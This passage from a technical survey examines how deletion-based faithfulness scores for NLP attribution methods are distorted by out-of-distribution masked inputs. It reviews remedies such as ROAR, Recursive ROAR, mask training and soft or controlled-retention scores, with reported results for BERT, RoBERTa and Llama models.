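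The paper lists eleven earlier studies that compare AOPC scores across models and warns that their findings may be misleading. Most propose a new architecture or training procedure and report that it makes explanations more faithful. Three compare explanations in different settings, and these include *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* and Chrysostomou and Aletras' study of out-of-domain reviews.

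The objection to the out-of-domain study is slightly different, because Chrysostomou and Aletras compare in-domain and out-of-domain scores using the same trained classifier, which rules out differences between models. However, the limits also vary from text to text, and reviews from another source may have higher or lower limits for the same classifier. The study used Carton and colleagues' normalization, but, as the linear models show, this does not remove such differences. Edin and colleagues did not recalculate the results of any of the eleven studies, so their argument casts doubt on the comparisons without showing which of them would change.

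## Deleting words gives the classifier inputs it was not trained on

Deleting words can lower a classifier's prediction by removing evidence or by leaving a kind of text that its training never covered. A sentiment classifier, for example, learns from complete sentences, so the probability of "positive" may fall on "The … … and … words" because the input is a fragment. Deletion scores don't separate the two effects and count the whole fall as a sign that the deleted words mattered. A fragment can also happen to push the classifier back towards its original answer, which hides the loss of important words.

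Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, raised this objection for images and showed how much accuracy a network can lose because its inputs are unlike its training data. Their network labelled 76.68% of test photographs correctly, but only 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of each photograph's pixels with a constant value. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore held enough information for most of the correct answers, and the original network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images. Missing information accounts for only about 13 of the 76 points lost, at least for a network trained on the altered photographs. The proportions may differ for text, because neighbouring pixels are largely redundant, while a single "not" can change the meaning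 of a sentence.

### What people expect an explanation to describe

Hase, Xie and Bansal share the concern in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, but they find this argument for it too weak. They reply that, for a single trained model, replacing the words clearly caused the drop. A model trained on such fragments might have responded differently, but it would not be the model being explained.

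Hase and colleagues borrow the term "socially misaligned" from Jacovi and Goldberg to describe an explanation that conveys one kind of information when people expect another. They suggest that people expect highlighted words to show what the model learned to treat as evidence during training. When an input is unlike anything in the training data, the output depends more on factors that readers don't have in mind, such as the random starting weights, the order of the training examples and the developer's choice of settings.

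Their example is a BERT model that classifies the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. To test an explanation, the analyst replaces the word with BERT's mask token. This turns every word into the same input, a lone mask token, which never occurred in the fine-tuning data. Suppose two training runs with different random seeds both give "superb" a 98% probability of being positive, but the first gives the mask token 90% and the second 30%. The comprehensiveness of "superb" is then 0.08 in the first run and 0.68 in the second. Both models give "superb" the same probability, so the difference comes entirely from their outputs for the mask token, which the training data did not determine.

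How much this matters in practice depends on how strongly seeds and settings affect real scores, which Hase and colleagues left to later work. It also depends on what someone wants to learn from the explanation. Someone who expects to give a classifier damaged text, for example from a faulty scanner, has good reason to care how it responds to missing text. But most people who look at highlights want to know why the model classified an intact review as it did, and the objection holds for them.

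### Five ways to delete a token

How unfamiliar a fragment is to the classifier depends partly on how the analyst removes the words. Hase and colleagues compared five removal operations:

- cutting the tokens out and closing the gap;
- replacing each one with the mask token;
- replacing each one's embedding with zeros;
- hiding the tokens from attention, so that the other tokens cannot draw on them but keep their original positions;
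- filling the gaps with words that a pre-trained model considers likely, and averaging the prediction over ten such fillings.

They trained BERT and RoBERTa with ten random seeds each on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, and on the film-review sentences of SST-2. They then removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens and measured accuracy. Removing tokens lowers accuracy somewhat in any case because information is lost, but that effect should be about the same for every removal operation. Differences in accuracy between the operations therefore indicate how badly each one disturbs the classifier.

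Hiding tokens from attention and replacing them with the mask token worked best. The better of these two beat the third-best operation by up to the following margins, in percentage points:

| Model | SNLI | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| RoBERTa | 5.5 | 4.7 |

Other gaps were larger. For BERT on film reviews, zero embeddings were up to 10.5 points worse than the mask token. BERT is pre-trained on text that contains mask tokens, which may be why it performs better with them.

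Filling the gaps with likely words was often more than 10 points worse than the best operation, which is surprising because it is the only one of the five that gives the classifier something like a complete sentence. Part of the difference may come from the set-up. For the other four operations, the researchers deleted ten different random sets of tokens from each text and took a majority vote over the ten predictions. Even with 80% of the tokens missing, each word had about an 89% chance of appearing in at least one of the ten versions. Filling the gaps was so slow that they used only one set per text. The filled-in words can also introduce false evidence, such as "great" in "a … film".

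The removal operation changes the deletion scores as well. Crothers and colleagues removed words from the phrase "The beautiful images and solemn words" in two ways, and recorded the probability of "positive" after each step:

| Words removed so far | Replaced with an "unknown word" token | Cut out |
|---|---|---|
| none | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| beautiful | 97.6% | 98.6% |
| beautiful, images | 96.4% | 96.4% |
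| beautiful, images, solemn | 71.7% | 88.0% |
| the same three and "The" | 86.0% | 94.2% |
| the same three, "The" and "and" | 94.8% | 94.6% |

The comprehensiveness of "beautiful, images, solemn" is 0.11 when the words are cut out and 0.27 when they are masked. After the third step, the probability of "positive" rises again. Replacing "The" and "and" raised it from 71.7% to 94.8%, although neither word is evidence against the film. Lost evidence does not explain this 23-point rise well, but a default answer of "positive" for nearly empty text would. A score averaged over many deletion steps includes these late steps, so it depends partly on that default.

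### Training on texts with missing words

Hase and colleagues propose training the classifier on such fragments. For every text in a training batch, they add a copy in which only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens are visible, keeping the original label. The label may no longer fit, for instance if the deletion has removed the only "not" in a review. They argue that this is acceptable because an ideal classifier would learn to base its probabilities on the remaining evidence and account for the fact that some is missing.

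For BERT on SNLI, this training raised accuracy on texts with missing tokens by up to 22.9 points. It also nearly eliminated the differences between the four removal operations tested. Accuracy on intact texts fell by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets, and the largest loss was 1.5 points, on medical trial reports.

The researchers then compared deletion scores for BERT classifiers with and without this training. They took rationales from attribution methods such as LIME and integrated gradients, and from random search, which tries up to a thousand random rationales and keeps the one with the best score. In each cell below, the first number is comprehensiveness with ordinary training and the second is comprehensiveness when training included texts with missing words.

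| Dataset | LIME | Integrated gradients | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 0.82 → 0.75 | 0.34 → 0.43 | 0.87 → 0.85 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 0.52 → 0.36 | 0.17 → 0.12 | 0.56 → 0.32 |
| Evidence Inference (medical trials) | 0.48 → 0.34 | 0.27 → 0.21 | 0.43 → 0.26 |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 0.34 → 0.22 | 0.18 → 0.14 | 0.32 → 0.19 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 0.40 → 0.29 | 0.16 → 0.12 | 0.35 → 0.22 |

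Comprehensiveness fell in 14 of these 15 cases, by as much as 0.24 for random search on BoolQ. Sufficiency improved on all five datasets for integrated gradients, but for random search it worsened by 0.17 on SNLI and changed much less on the other four.

Hase and colleagues conclude that the scores are easier to optimize on unfamiliar inputs, because deletions that send the classifier's confidence to 0 or 1 are easier to find. They warn against preferring ordinary training on the grounds that its models look easier to explain.

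However, the lower comprehensiveness has another possible explanation. A classifier that must label texts from a few random tokens learns to use whatever clues remain, so it may really depend less on any particular set of words. The lower score would then describe the changed model correctly. As Hase and colleagues replied to Hooker and colleagues, a model with different training data is a different model. Comparing the two models therefore can't show how much of the ordinary model's score came from unfamiliar inputs, and Edin and colleagues caution against this kind of comparison between models.

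Random deletions also only approximate the deletions in a real test, which target the words that an attribution method ranks highest. Training on those would take up to a thousand times as many model runs. When the researchers used real explanations only in the last round of training, the scores were sometimes similar to those of ordinary models. They took this as a sign that models trained this way had not become as robust.

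*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) has since built this idea into a definition of faithfulness. Under that definition, an attribution is faithful only if it predicts the effects of a given family of edits within a stated tolerance and the model's training covered edits of that kind. An ordinary fine-tuned BERT was not trained on the deletions used to compute comprehensiveness, so even an excellent score would not make an explanation faithful in this sense.

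A cheaper correction leaves the model as it is and adjusts its output. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, measure how far the predicted classes shift when random parts of the input are missing. Imagine a classifier that calls 50% of complete reviews positive, but 80% of the same reviews once half their words are gone. The bias is then

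$$0.8 \ln\frac{0.8}{0.5} + 0.2 \ln\frac{0.2}{0.5} \approx 0.19$$

and it would be 0 if the shares had stayed the same. To reduce it, they fit a linear adjustment of the model's output scores, so that predictions on damaged inputs match the predictions on intact ones. On medical data, including exam questions for the language model Llama-3.1-8B, the adjustment often reduced the bias more than fine-tuning did. The measure covers only overall class shares, so it misses errors that cancel out between texts. The main test of whether explanations improved used brain scans, which leaves the benefit for text classifiers uncertain.

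### Searching directly for a good score

Random search picks candidates at random, but it runs the classifier on each one and keeps the one that does best on the score being tested, so it is not a random baseline. With the same number of model runs, it had better sufficiency than LIME in nine of ten comparisons, which covered five datasets and the two kinds of training. The largest gap was 0.215, on SNLI. LIME had better comprehensiveness in seven of the ten.

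Hase and colleagues also introduced a more efficient search. It starts from ten random rationales, repeatedly swaps tokens inside each rationale for tokens outside it, and keeps a swap only if the score improves. It had the best sufficiency in all ten comparisons.

The best of a thousand guesses usually scores better on sufficiency than LIME, so it would usually be the more faithful explanation if sufficiency defined faithfulness. If the score is only imperfect evidence of faithfulness, a method that optimizes it directly may also exploit its flaws, since a search can choose fragments on which the classifier happens to be overconfident. On the medical trial reports, the new search found rationales with an average sufficiency of −0.21. The average was −0.20 for classifiers trained on texts with missing words, so unfamiliar input is probably not the main reason the value is negative. The reports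 may contain evidence for more than one answer, and the search can leave out the evidence for the other answers.

Hase and colleagues accept optimizing the scores directly as long as the model has trained on incomplete texts. Zhou and Shah tested whether their beam search exploits quirks of a model without such training, the RoBERTa sentiment classifier on which the search had beaten LIME. They added random noise to the word rankings so that words changed places. If the search had relied on words that matter only in one odd fragment, its scores should have dropped sharply. Its comprehensiveness fell slightly faster than that of the other methods but remained the best even after many words had changed places. They concluded that the search exploits the model's quirks at most slightly, though they tested only one classifier on short sentences.

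Inflating the scores on purpose is much easier. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) raised them greatly with a program that recognizes texts with deleted words and changes the classifier's output only on those. Predictions and explanations for intact texts stayed the same.

### Two similar classifiers with very different scores

Crothers and colleagues found large differences in fidelity scores between BERT and RoBERTa classifiers that perform about equally well. They ranked the tokens with integrated gradients and computed their fidelity score, which is higher when fewer tokens have to be masked before the label changes. Each cell in the table lists the BERT result first and the RoBERTa result second. Macro F1 measures classification performance, giving every class equal weight.

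| Texts | Macro F1 | Fidelity | Label never changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 91.0 / 92.0 | 49.1 / 45.5 | 35.0% / 35.5% |
| Toxicity in Wikipedia comments | 90.3 / 90.7 | 30.4 / 11.8 | 9% / 86% |
| Toxicity in Civil Comments | 83.6 / 83.0 | 10.3 / 5.0 | 88% / 94% |
| Tweets about climate change | 65.0 / 74.6 | 67.8 / 72.2 | 5.5% / 14% |

The problem is clearest on the Wikipedia comments. RoBERTa's label never changed on 86% of them, and each of those comments contributed zero to its fidelity of 11.8. The score therefore doesn't mean that the label typically changed after 88% of the tokens were deleted. The other 14% of comments must average 0.118 / 0.14 = 0.84, so their labels changed after only about 16% of the tokens were deleted. For BERT, whose label changed on 91% of the comments, the same calculation gives 0.304 / 0.91 = 0.33, or about 67% of the tokens. So when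 RoBERTa's label did change, it took far fewer deletions than BERT's, even though RoBERTa's overall score is far lower.

About 91% of the comments in the validation set are not toxic. If the sample had a similar mix, BERT must have relabelled most of the harmless comments as toxic once enough of their words were missing. RoBERTa mostly kept classifying them as harmless, which is more sensible, because removing words from a polite comment is very unlikely to make it abusive. BERT's mistake on meaningless text therefore raises its fidelity score. According to Crothers and colleagues, an earlier study found lower scores for RoBERTa than for BERT and suggested that RoBERTa may be less interpretable. They attribute such gaps to how each model reacts to masking.

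Crothers and colleagues tested whether masked texts are unusual inputs for the models by comparing the networks' internal representations. They averaged the token vectors from the second-last layer and measured the average's distance from the centre of the original dataset. The distance grew with the number of masked tokens in every case, and the representations became more uniform. Film-review sentences averaged about 12 tokens, and masking just two moved them well outside the original texts. The Wikipedia comments averaged 97 tokens, so each masked token had less effect, but most of the tokens had to be masked before the label changed.

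Some of this movement is unavoidable, because the average includes the vectors at the masked positions. The measurements also don't prove that unusual representations cause the label changes, though that explanation fits the results for RoBERTa, whose representations of the Wikipedia comments moved less than BERT's and whose labels changed far less often.

### Masking as an attack on the classifier

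An adversarial attack on a text classifier changes a few words to alter the predicted label but not the correct one. Crothers and colleagues point out that masking important words can meet the same definition. In one of their examples, a classifier correctly labels a report about a recall vote in Venezuela as world news. An attack that replaces "vote" with "election" changes the label to business news, and so does masking "vote". A deletion test counts the change caused by masking in favour of the explanation, but a developer would see it as a sign that the classifier is too easy to mislead.

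Texts that attackers had altered usually had higher fidelity scores than the originals. For BERT on Wikipedia comments, the score rose from 30.4 to between 70.3 and 79.3, depending on the attack. A successful attack relies on a few altered words, so the attribution method ranks those words highly, and masking them often restores the original label.

Training on attacked texts had no consistent effect on fidelity. On ordinary film-review sentences, fidelity stayed between 42.0 and 49.9 for both models, whichever attack the training used. On Civil Comments, RoBERTa's fidelity rose from 5.0 to between 60.3 and 86.9. All the rankings came from integrated gradients, so a change in explanation method can't account for the rise.

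Crothers and colleagues propose calling the measured property "sensitivity to iterative masking" and advise against using it to decide which of two models is more interpretable. They still consider it useful for comparing explanations of a single model. But even for a single model, different attribution methods delete different words, and one method may leave a fragment that is less like the classifier's training data than another method does.

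### Large language models that can answer without the text

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that deletion tests are unreliable for large language models. A model may answer from what it learned in training rather than from the text it is given, in which case removing words changes nothing. The paper adds that unnatural text can make a model refuse to answer, and that removing even a comma can change its answer. Both effects change the output for reasons that have little to do with lost evidence.

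In *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues, 2024), masking every word of the input changed at most 1.7% of the answers from Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B on sentence pairs and on fact-checking before any fine-tuning. Stored knowledge is unlikely to explain this, because the masked input contains no claim to compare with that knowledge. Fayyaz and colleagues think the models tend to give a default answer. For example, Llama-2 predicted "entailment" for more than 80% of the sentence pairs. After fine-tuning, masking every word changed 69% of Mistral's answers and 57% of Llama-2's on the sentence pairs. On a third task, recognizing medical professions from short biographies, the models were already accurate without fine-tuning, and masking every word changed all of Mistral's answers and 71% of Llama-2's.

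The stored-knowledge argument better fits the results in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026), which evaluates explanations of generated biographies. Removing the selected sentences had only a limited effect, whichever attribution method was used. According to the paper, this is because the models can write plausible text from memory.

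Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge that if the answer stays the same because the model never used the highlighted words, the highlights are unfaithful and a low score is correct. The harder case is a model that uses the text when it is present but relies on memory when it is missing. This resembles the review with both "superb" and "wonderful", except that the second source is inside the model, so deleting text cannot remove it.

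## Retraining, mask training and partial deletion as remedies

If deletion scores are misleading because the classifier never trained on texts with missing words, one remedy is to train a new classifier on such texts and test that one instead. Hooker and colleagues proposed this for images and called it ROAR ("remove and retrain").

### Removing and retraining

ROAR requires a trained network, its training and test data, and an attribution method. The researcher computes attributions for every input in both sets and replaces the highest-scoring 10% of features in each input with an uninformative value, such as the average colour. The researcher then trains a new network from scratch on the altered training set and measures its accuracy on the altered test set, which gives one point on a curve. Larger deletions, up to 90%, give the other points. Repeating the procedure with randomly chosen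 features gives a second curve for comparison. If the attributions are good, their curve should be lower than the random one, because deleting the features they rank highest removes more of the useful information.

Hooker and colleagues first tried this on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. They deleted the features in the worst possible order, leaving the four informative ones until last. Accuracy still fell quickly without retraining, so the wrong ranking looked like a good one. When they retrained the model, accuracy held steady until 12 of the 16 features were gone.

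Their results on photographs were similar. Integrated gradients and two other gradient methods appeared to find important pixels when the networks were not retrained, but all three did worse than random deletion after retraining. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which each combine 15 attributions from noisy copies of an image, did far better than random deletion. The experiments used 540 altered datasets and five networks for each, or 2,700 training runs.

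### Why redundant words defeat the test

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, adapted ROAR to text and tried to fix its main weakness. In their example, "The movie is great. I really liked it," a classifier may rely only on "great", and an attribution method may correctly rank that word first. ROAR masks "great" and retrains the classifier, which learns to use "liked" instead. Accuracy hardly falls, so the faithful attribution looks no better than a random one. When accuracy stays flat as words are masked, ROAR therefore can't show whether an attribution is faithful.

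Their version, Recursive ROAR, recalculates the attributions after every step. It masks the top 10% of tokens, trains a new classifier, computes that classifier's attributions, and masks another 10% while keeping the earlier masks. Once the new classifier depends on "liked", a faithful method will rank that word highly and the next step will mask it. On the artificial data with four informative features, Recursive ROAR matched the curve for the correct ranking, while ordinary ROAR did not.

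To summarize a curve in one number, Madsen and colleagues compare it with the random curve. Let $r_i$ be the share of tokens masked at step $i$, $p_i$ the classifier's performance when the attribution method chooses the masks, $b_i$ its performance with random masks, and $b_I$ its performance with everything masked. The relative area between the curves is

$$\text{RACU} = \frac{\sum_i \tfrac{1}{2}(r_{i+1}-r_i)\big[(b_i-p_i)+(b_{i+1}-p_{i+1})\big]}{\sum_i \tfrac{1}{2}(r_{i+1}-r_i)\big[(b_i-b_I)+(b_{i+1}-b_I)\big]}$$

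For example, suppose accuracy is 90% on intact texts and 50% on fully masked ones. With half the tokens masked, accuracy is 70% if the masks are random and 60% if the attribution method chooses them. The area between the two curves is 5 and the area between the random curve and the 50% floor is 20, so RACU is 5/20, or 25%. A score of zero means the method is no better than random.

Madsen and colleagues tested RoBERTa and an older type of network, an LSTM with an attention layer, with five random seeds each. Besides reviews and sentence pairs, their data included hospital records (Anemia and Diabetes) and bAbI, a set of artificial reading puzzles whose answers require one, two or three sentences of a passage. The table gives RACU in percent for three of the four attribution methods they compared. "Gradient" is the size of the gradient for each token, not multiplied by the input.

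| Dataset | Attention, LSTM | Gradient, LSTM | Integrated gradients, LSTM | Gradient, RoBERTa | Integrated gradients, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anemia | 7.6 | 1.0 | 4.9 | 18.2 | 12.5 |
| Diabetes | 66.5 | 57.4 | 11.4 | 57.9 | 26.1 |
| IMDB film reviews | 29.8 | 3.1 | 32.5 | 25.4 | 35.1 |
| SST film-review sentences | 15.7 | 7.6 | 37.8 | 26.1 | 32.9 |
| SNLI sentence pairs | 36.5 | 18.7 | −13.9 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
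| bAbI, one sentence | 66.5 | 66.1 | 59.1 | 64.2 | 48.2 |
| bAbI, two sentences | 75.4 | 66.3 | 34.6 | 57.8 | 42.0 |
| bAbI, three sentences | 77.7 | 73.0 | 25.9 | 34.0 | −27.9 |

No method was best for every dataset and network. Integrated gradients scored below plain gradients on five of the eight datasets for each network, even though it needed 50 gradient computations per text. On sentence pairs, it was worse than random for the LSTM but the best method for RoBERTa. Recursion also changed the results on the Diabetes records, which are long and repetitive. Ordinary ROAR could not distinguish plain gradients from random masks for either network, while Recursive ROAR gave plain gradients a RACU of more than 57%.

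The 10% steps still miss some redundancy, because a single step can mask dozens of tokens before the method recalculates token importance. On the Diabetes records, Madsen and colleagues also masked tokens one at a time. Masking ten tokens this way lowered RoBERTa's performance to 55%, while masking about 51 tokens in one step lowered it only to 65%. Masking one token at a time is the more accurate test, but it needs a round of training for each token, so the researchers stopped after ten.

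Retraining can also let the new classifier learn from the masks. The attributions explain the correct label, so "bad" gets a high score in negative reviews and the test masks it there. Any remaining "bad" then occurs in a positive review, and the new classifier can learn that "bad" means "positive". This raises its performance, which makes the attribution method look less faithful than it is. Madsen and colleagues saw this rise for RoBERTa on the hardest bAbI puzzles, where integrated gradients got its score of −27.9. They argue that this effect can lower a faithfulness score but not raise it.

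### Retraining replaces the classifier

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one that produced the attributions. They argue that if accuracy falls, the deleted features were very likely informative to the original network too. This is reasonable, but the size of the fall depends on what else the dataset contains. When Ribeiro and colleagues removed many of the message-header words from posts about atheism and Christianity and retrained the classifier, accuracy on the original archive fell by only about five points. That fall depends on how well the remaining text could replace the headers, so it may greatly understate how much the first classifier relied on them.

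Madsen and colleagues accordingly describe Recursive ROAR as a test of an architecture on a task, and use the variation between seeds to estimate how one trained classifier is likely to behave. Someone deciding whether to trust a particular classifier's highlights has only this indirect estimate. The test also uses explanations of the correct labels, so it doesn't measure whether the highlights for a wrong prediction are faithful, and wrong predictions tend to be more common on unfamiliar text.

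Neither version tests the explanations of an original film-review classifier when it is applied to restaurant reviews, because both train new classifiers. If the new classifiers train on masked restaurant reviews, the domain shift disappears. If they train on masked film reviews, each point on the curve belongs to a different classifier, and some may transfer to restaurant reviews better than others. A fall in accuracy could then reflect poorer transfer as well as the loss of important words.

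### Training the classifier with masks from the start

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, avoid the replacement by fine-tuning the classifier on masked texts before anyone uses it. They leave half of the texts in each training batch intact. For each of the others, they draw a masking rate at random between 0% and 100% and mask about that share of the tokens. Hase and colleagues had used a few fixed rates for similar training. The continuous range matters because the test masks texts step by step until every token is masked.

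The test is Recursive ROAR without retraining. It masks the top 10% of tokens, recalculates the attributions with the same classifier, masks another 10%, and compares the performance curve with the curve for random masks. The classifier never trains on texts masked according to the attributions, so it cannot learn the correct label from the pattern of masks.

Madsen and colleagues tried mask training on 16 datasets with two sizes of RoBERTa. Performance on intact texts did not fall, though training took roughly twice as many passes over the data. On two of the bAbI datasets, training sometimes failed to converge, in up to three of five runs for the larger model. When every token was masked, classifiers with ordinary fine-tuning did worse than always guessing the most common class, while those with mask training did at least as well as that guess. This is the best one can expect when only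 the length of the text remains.

Nobody knows what performance to expect on partly masked texts, so the researchers checked the network's internal states with a statistical test named MaSF. The test first records these states for validation texts with random masks. For each dimension of each layer, it takes the largest value over all tokens in a new text and measures how unusual that value is compared with the validation texts. If 990 of 1,000 validation texts had a smaller value, the p-value is 0.01. Unusually small values also get low p-values. The test then combines the p-values for all dimensions and layers into one per text, and combines those into one for the dataset. A dataset p-value below 0.05 indicates that at least some of the masked texts are out of distribution.

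Mask-trained classifiers passed this check consistently, whichever attribution method had chosen the masks, while classifiers with ordinary fine-tuning generally did not. Madsen and colleagues blame a few exceptions at 100% masking on the small number of fully masked texts in the reference data, since the classifiers performed as expected there. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because the test starts by assuming that the masked texts are in distribution, and a pass shows only a lack of evidence against that assumption.

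The next table compares the results for film-review sentences with those from Recursive ROAR, again as RACU in percent. The absolute version of a method ranks words by the size of their contribution, whether they support or oppose the label. The signed version ranks supporting words first.

| Attribution method | With mask training | Recursive ROAR |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 40.4 | 26.1 |
| Input times gradient, absolute | 23.5 | 18.6 |
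| Integrated gradients, absolute | 45.3 | 32.9 |
| Integrated gradients, signed | 105.6 | not tested |
| Occlusion, signed | 171.3 | not tested |
| Beam search | 187.3 | not tested |

Scores can exceed 100% because masking only the supporting words leaves the opposing ones. The classifier may then predict the opposite label, and its accuracy falls below its level on an empty text. For signed methods, RACU is therefore not a percentage of the best possible result.

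Madsen and colleagues conclude that methods based on masking are the most faithful and that mask training makes explanations more faithful in general. The first conclusion needs some caution because occlusion and beam search both rank tokens by masking them, which gives them an advantage in a test that masks tokens. The second rests partly on the comparison with Recursive ROAR, which uses different classifiers and is affected by the label leak. The researchers could not run the obvious control, the same test on a classifier without mask training, because they consider the test invalid for such a classifier.

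The method is much faster than retraining at every step. Fine-tuning the smaller RoBERTa on IMDB took 1 hour 44 minutes, and the faithfulness test took another 13 minutes, not counting the attributions. Beam search was too slow for the four datasets with the longest texts. The main practical restriction is that developers have to choose mask training in advance, so it can't help with a classifier already in use. Mask training changes how RoBERTa is trained but not its architecture. In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) present models trained this way as a third option between explaining a finished black box and building an architecture that explains itself.

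### Would the statistical check work on text from another domain?

Mask training suits out-of-domain tests better than ROAR because a mask-trained film-review classifier can classify masked restaurant reviews without retraining. However, Madsen and colleagues checked each classifier only on texts from its own dataset. The check would be hard to interpret on restaurant reviews because its reference values come from film reviews, so even an intact restaurant review may look unusual. A low p-value could therefore be due to the masks or the subject matter.

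The results might even improve as the test masks more words, because a fully masked restaurant review is identical to a fully masked film review of the same length. Restaurant reviews could therefore fail the check when intact and pass when nearly empty, although nearly empty texts were the original worry. A single odd text can also cause a failure, since in a dataset of 1,000 texts, one p-value below 0.00005 makes the combined result significant at the 5% level.

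The reference values could instead come from randomly masked restaurant reviews, which need no labels. The check would then show whether an attribution method's masks produce stranger internal states than random masks do on the same kind of text. It still could not show that the classifier treats a mask in a restaurant review as missing information, because the classifier learned to do this only for film reviews.

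### Deleting part of each word

*Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* leaves the classifier alone and softens the deletion. Instead of removing or keeping whole tokens, the soft scores erase a random part of every token's embedding, and the attribution determines how much. With $x_i$ for the embedding of token $i$ and $a_i$ for its attribution, the altered embedding is

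$$x_i' = x_i \odot e_i, \qquad e_i \sim \text{Bernoulli}(q_i)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two lists element by element, and each element of $e_i$ is 1 with probability $q_i$ and 0 otherwise. For soft sufficiency, $q_i = a_i$, so important tokens keep most of their elements. For soft comprehensiveness, $q_i = 1 - a_i$, so important tokens lose most of them. The resulting probabilities go into Carton and colleagues' normalized formulas in place of those for the shortened texts.

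Suppose "great" has the embedding (0.5, −0.2, 0.8, 0.1) and an attribution of 0.75. Soft sufficiency keeps three of the four elements on average. If the random draw is (1, 0, 1, 1), the embedding becomes (0.5, 0, 0.8, 0.1). Soft comprehensiveness keeps one element on average, and the draw (0, 0, 1, 0) would leave (0, 0, 0.8, 0).

The soft scores take little computation and don't require choosing a rationale length, and they separated real attributions from random ones more often than the usual scores did. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* also describes them as more robust to distribution shift because they avoid removing whole tokens. This argument is less convincing, because a partly erased embedding does not correspond to any word, and soft sufficiency erases almost all of a token's embedding when its attribution is near zero. The procedure resembles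 dropout, a common training technique that sets random elements to zero, but dropout normally erases a much smaller share of the elements.

The attributions also have to lie between 0 and 1, and their overall size now affects the result. In a text of 300 tokens, for example, the average attention weight is 1/300. Without rescaling, soft sufficiency would erase nearly the whole text and soft comprehensiveness would erase almost nothing. Attention would then score badly on both measures even if it ranked the tokens perfectly.

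### Keeping the same amount of text for every method

In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) found this problem in a later version of the soft scores for decoder-only models, which generate text one token at a time. That version measures the change in the model's probabilities for every possible next token, not just for one class. It keeps or erases each token's whole embedding, using the attribution as the probability of keeping it. The expected share of tokens kept is therefore the average attribution, which differs greatly between methods. The table gives the uncorrected results for Llama-3.1-8B on IMDB reviews, where a higher sufficiency is better. Grad-ELLM is Huang and Chan's own attribution method, and value zeroing erases each token's representation inside the network to measure its effect.

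| Attribution method | Expected number of words kept | Soft sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random | 80 | 0.132 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| DeepLift | 20 | 0.087 |
| Gradient | 21 | 0.087 |
| Input times gradient | 19 | 0.086 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |

Random attributions came second, apparently because they left ten times as many words in the text as value zeroing did. Huang and Chan correct for this by raising every attribution $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$, which they choose separately for each method and text so that the average equals a fixed target $\pi$:

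$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Here $m$ is the number of tokens. For example, attributions of 0.81, 0.16 and 0.04 average about 0.34. If the target is 0.5, a power of $\alpha = 0.5$ turns them into 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2. The order of the tokens stays the same, and every method keeps half the text on average. Huang and Chan repeat this for 19 targets from 0.05 to 0.95, with 15 random draws for each, and report the area under the resulting curve. Each score takes 285 model runs per explained output token.

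The correction nearly reversed the sufficiency ranking on IMDB. Attention and value zeroing, previously the two worst methods, became the two best on both Llama and Mistral-7B. Random attributions dropped to last on both.

The results for comprehensiveness are harder to interpret. Grad-ELLM had the best average over five datasets for both models, but for one model its lead depended on BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions on which all the scores were unusually high. Value zeroing, attention and DeepLift would all have had better averages than Grad-ELLM for that model if BoolQ had been left out. On the film-review sentences of SST-2, random attributions came first for one model and second for the other. Huang and Chan note that most methods beat random attributions only when more than half the text remains. They aren't sure whether the methods rank the top words badly or the models need more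 context.

The same correction could help with comparisons between domains. If a method gives flatter attributions on restaurant reviews than on film reviews, its uncorrected soft scores will differ between the two even if it ranks the words equally well. Fixing $\pi$ removes that difference. However, $\pi$ is a share of the text, not a number of words, so half of a long review still contains more evidence than half of a short one. Huang and Chan also acknowledge that the erased embeddings may remain unlike anything in the model's training data.

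### Requiring explanations to predict the effect of an edit

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the Guide Labs team calls the two parts of its definition of faithfulness agreement and validity. Agreement limits the gap between the change in the output score that the attributions predict for an edit, $\widehat{\Delta \ell}$, and the observed change, $\Delta \ell$:

$$|\Delta \ell - \widehat{\Delta \ell}| \le \xi$$

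Here $\xi$ is the tolerance, and validity requires that the model was trained on edits of this kind. Comprehensiveness uses no tolerance and does not require validity. It is higher when deleting the top words causes a larger fall in the model's output, whether or not the attributions predicted the size of that fall.

Agreement is hard to achieve when words are redundant. Suppose that masking either "superb" or "wonderful" alone leaves the output unchanged, masking both lowers it by 1, and the predicted effect of masking both is the sum of their attributions. The attributions with the smallest maximum error are then 1/3 each. They predict a fall of 1/3 for masking one word, where the true fall is 0, and of 2/3 for masking both, where the true fall is 1, so every prediction is wrong by 1/3. With a tolerance below 1/3, no explanation that assigns one number to each word could count as faithful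 to this model.

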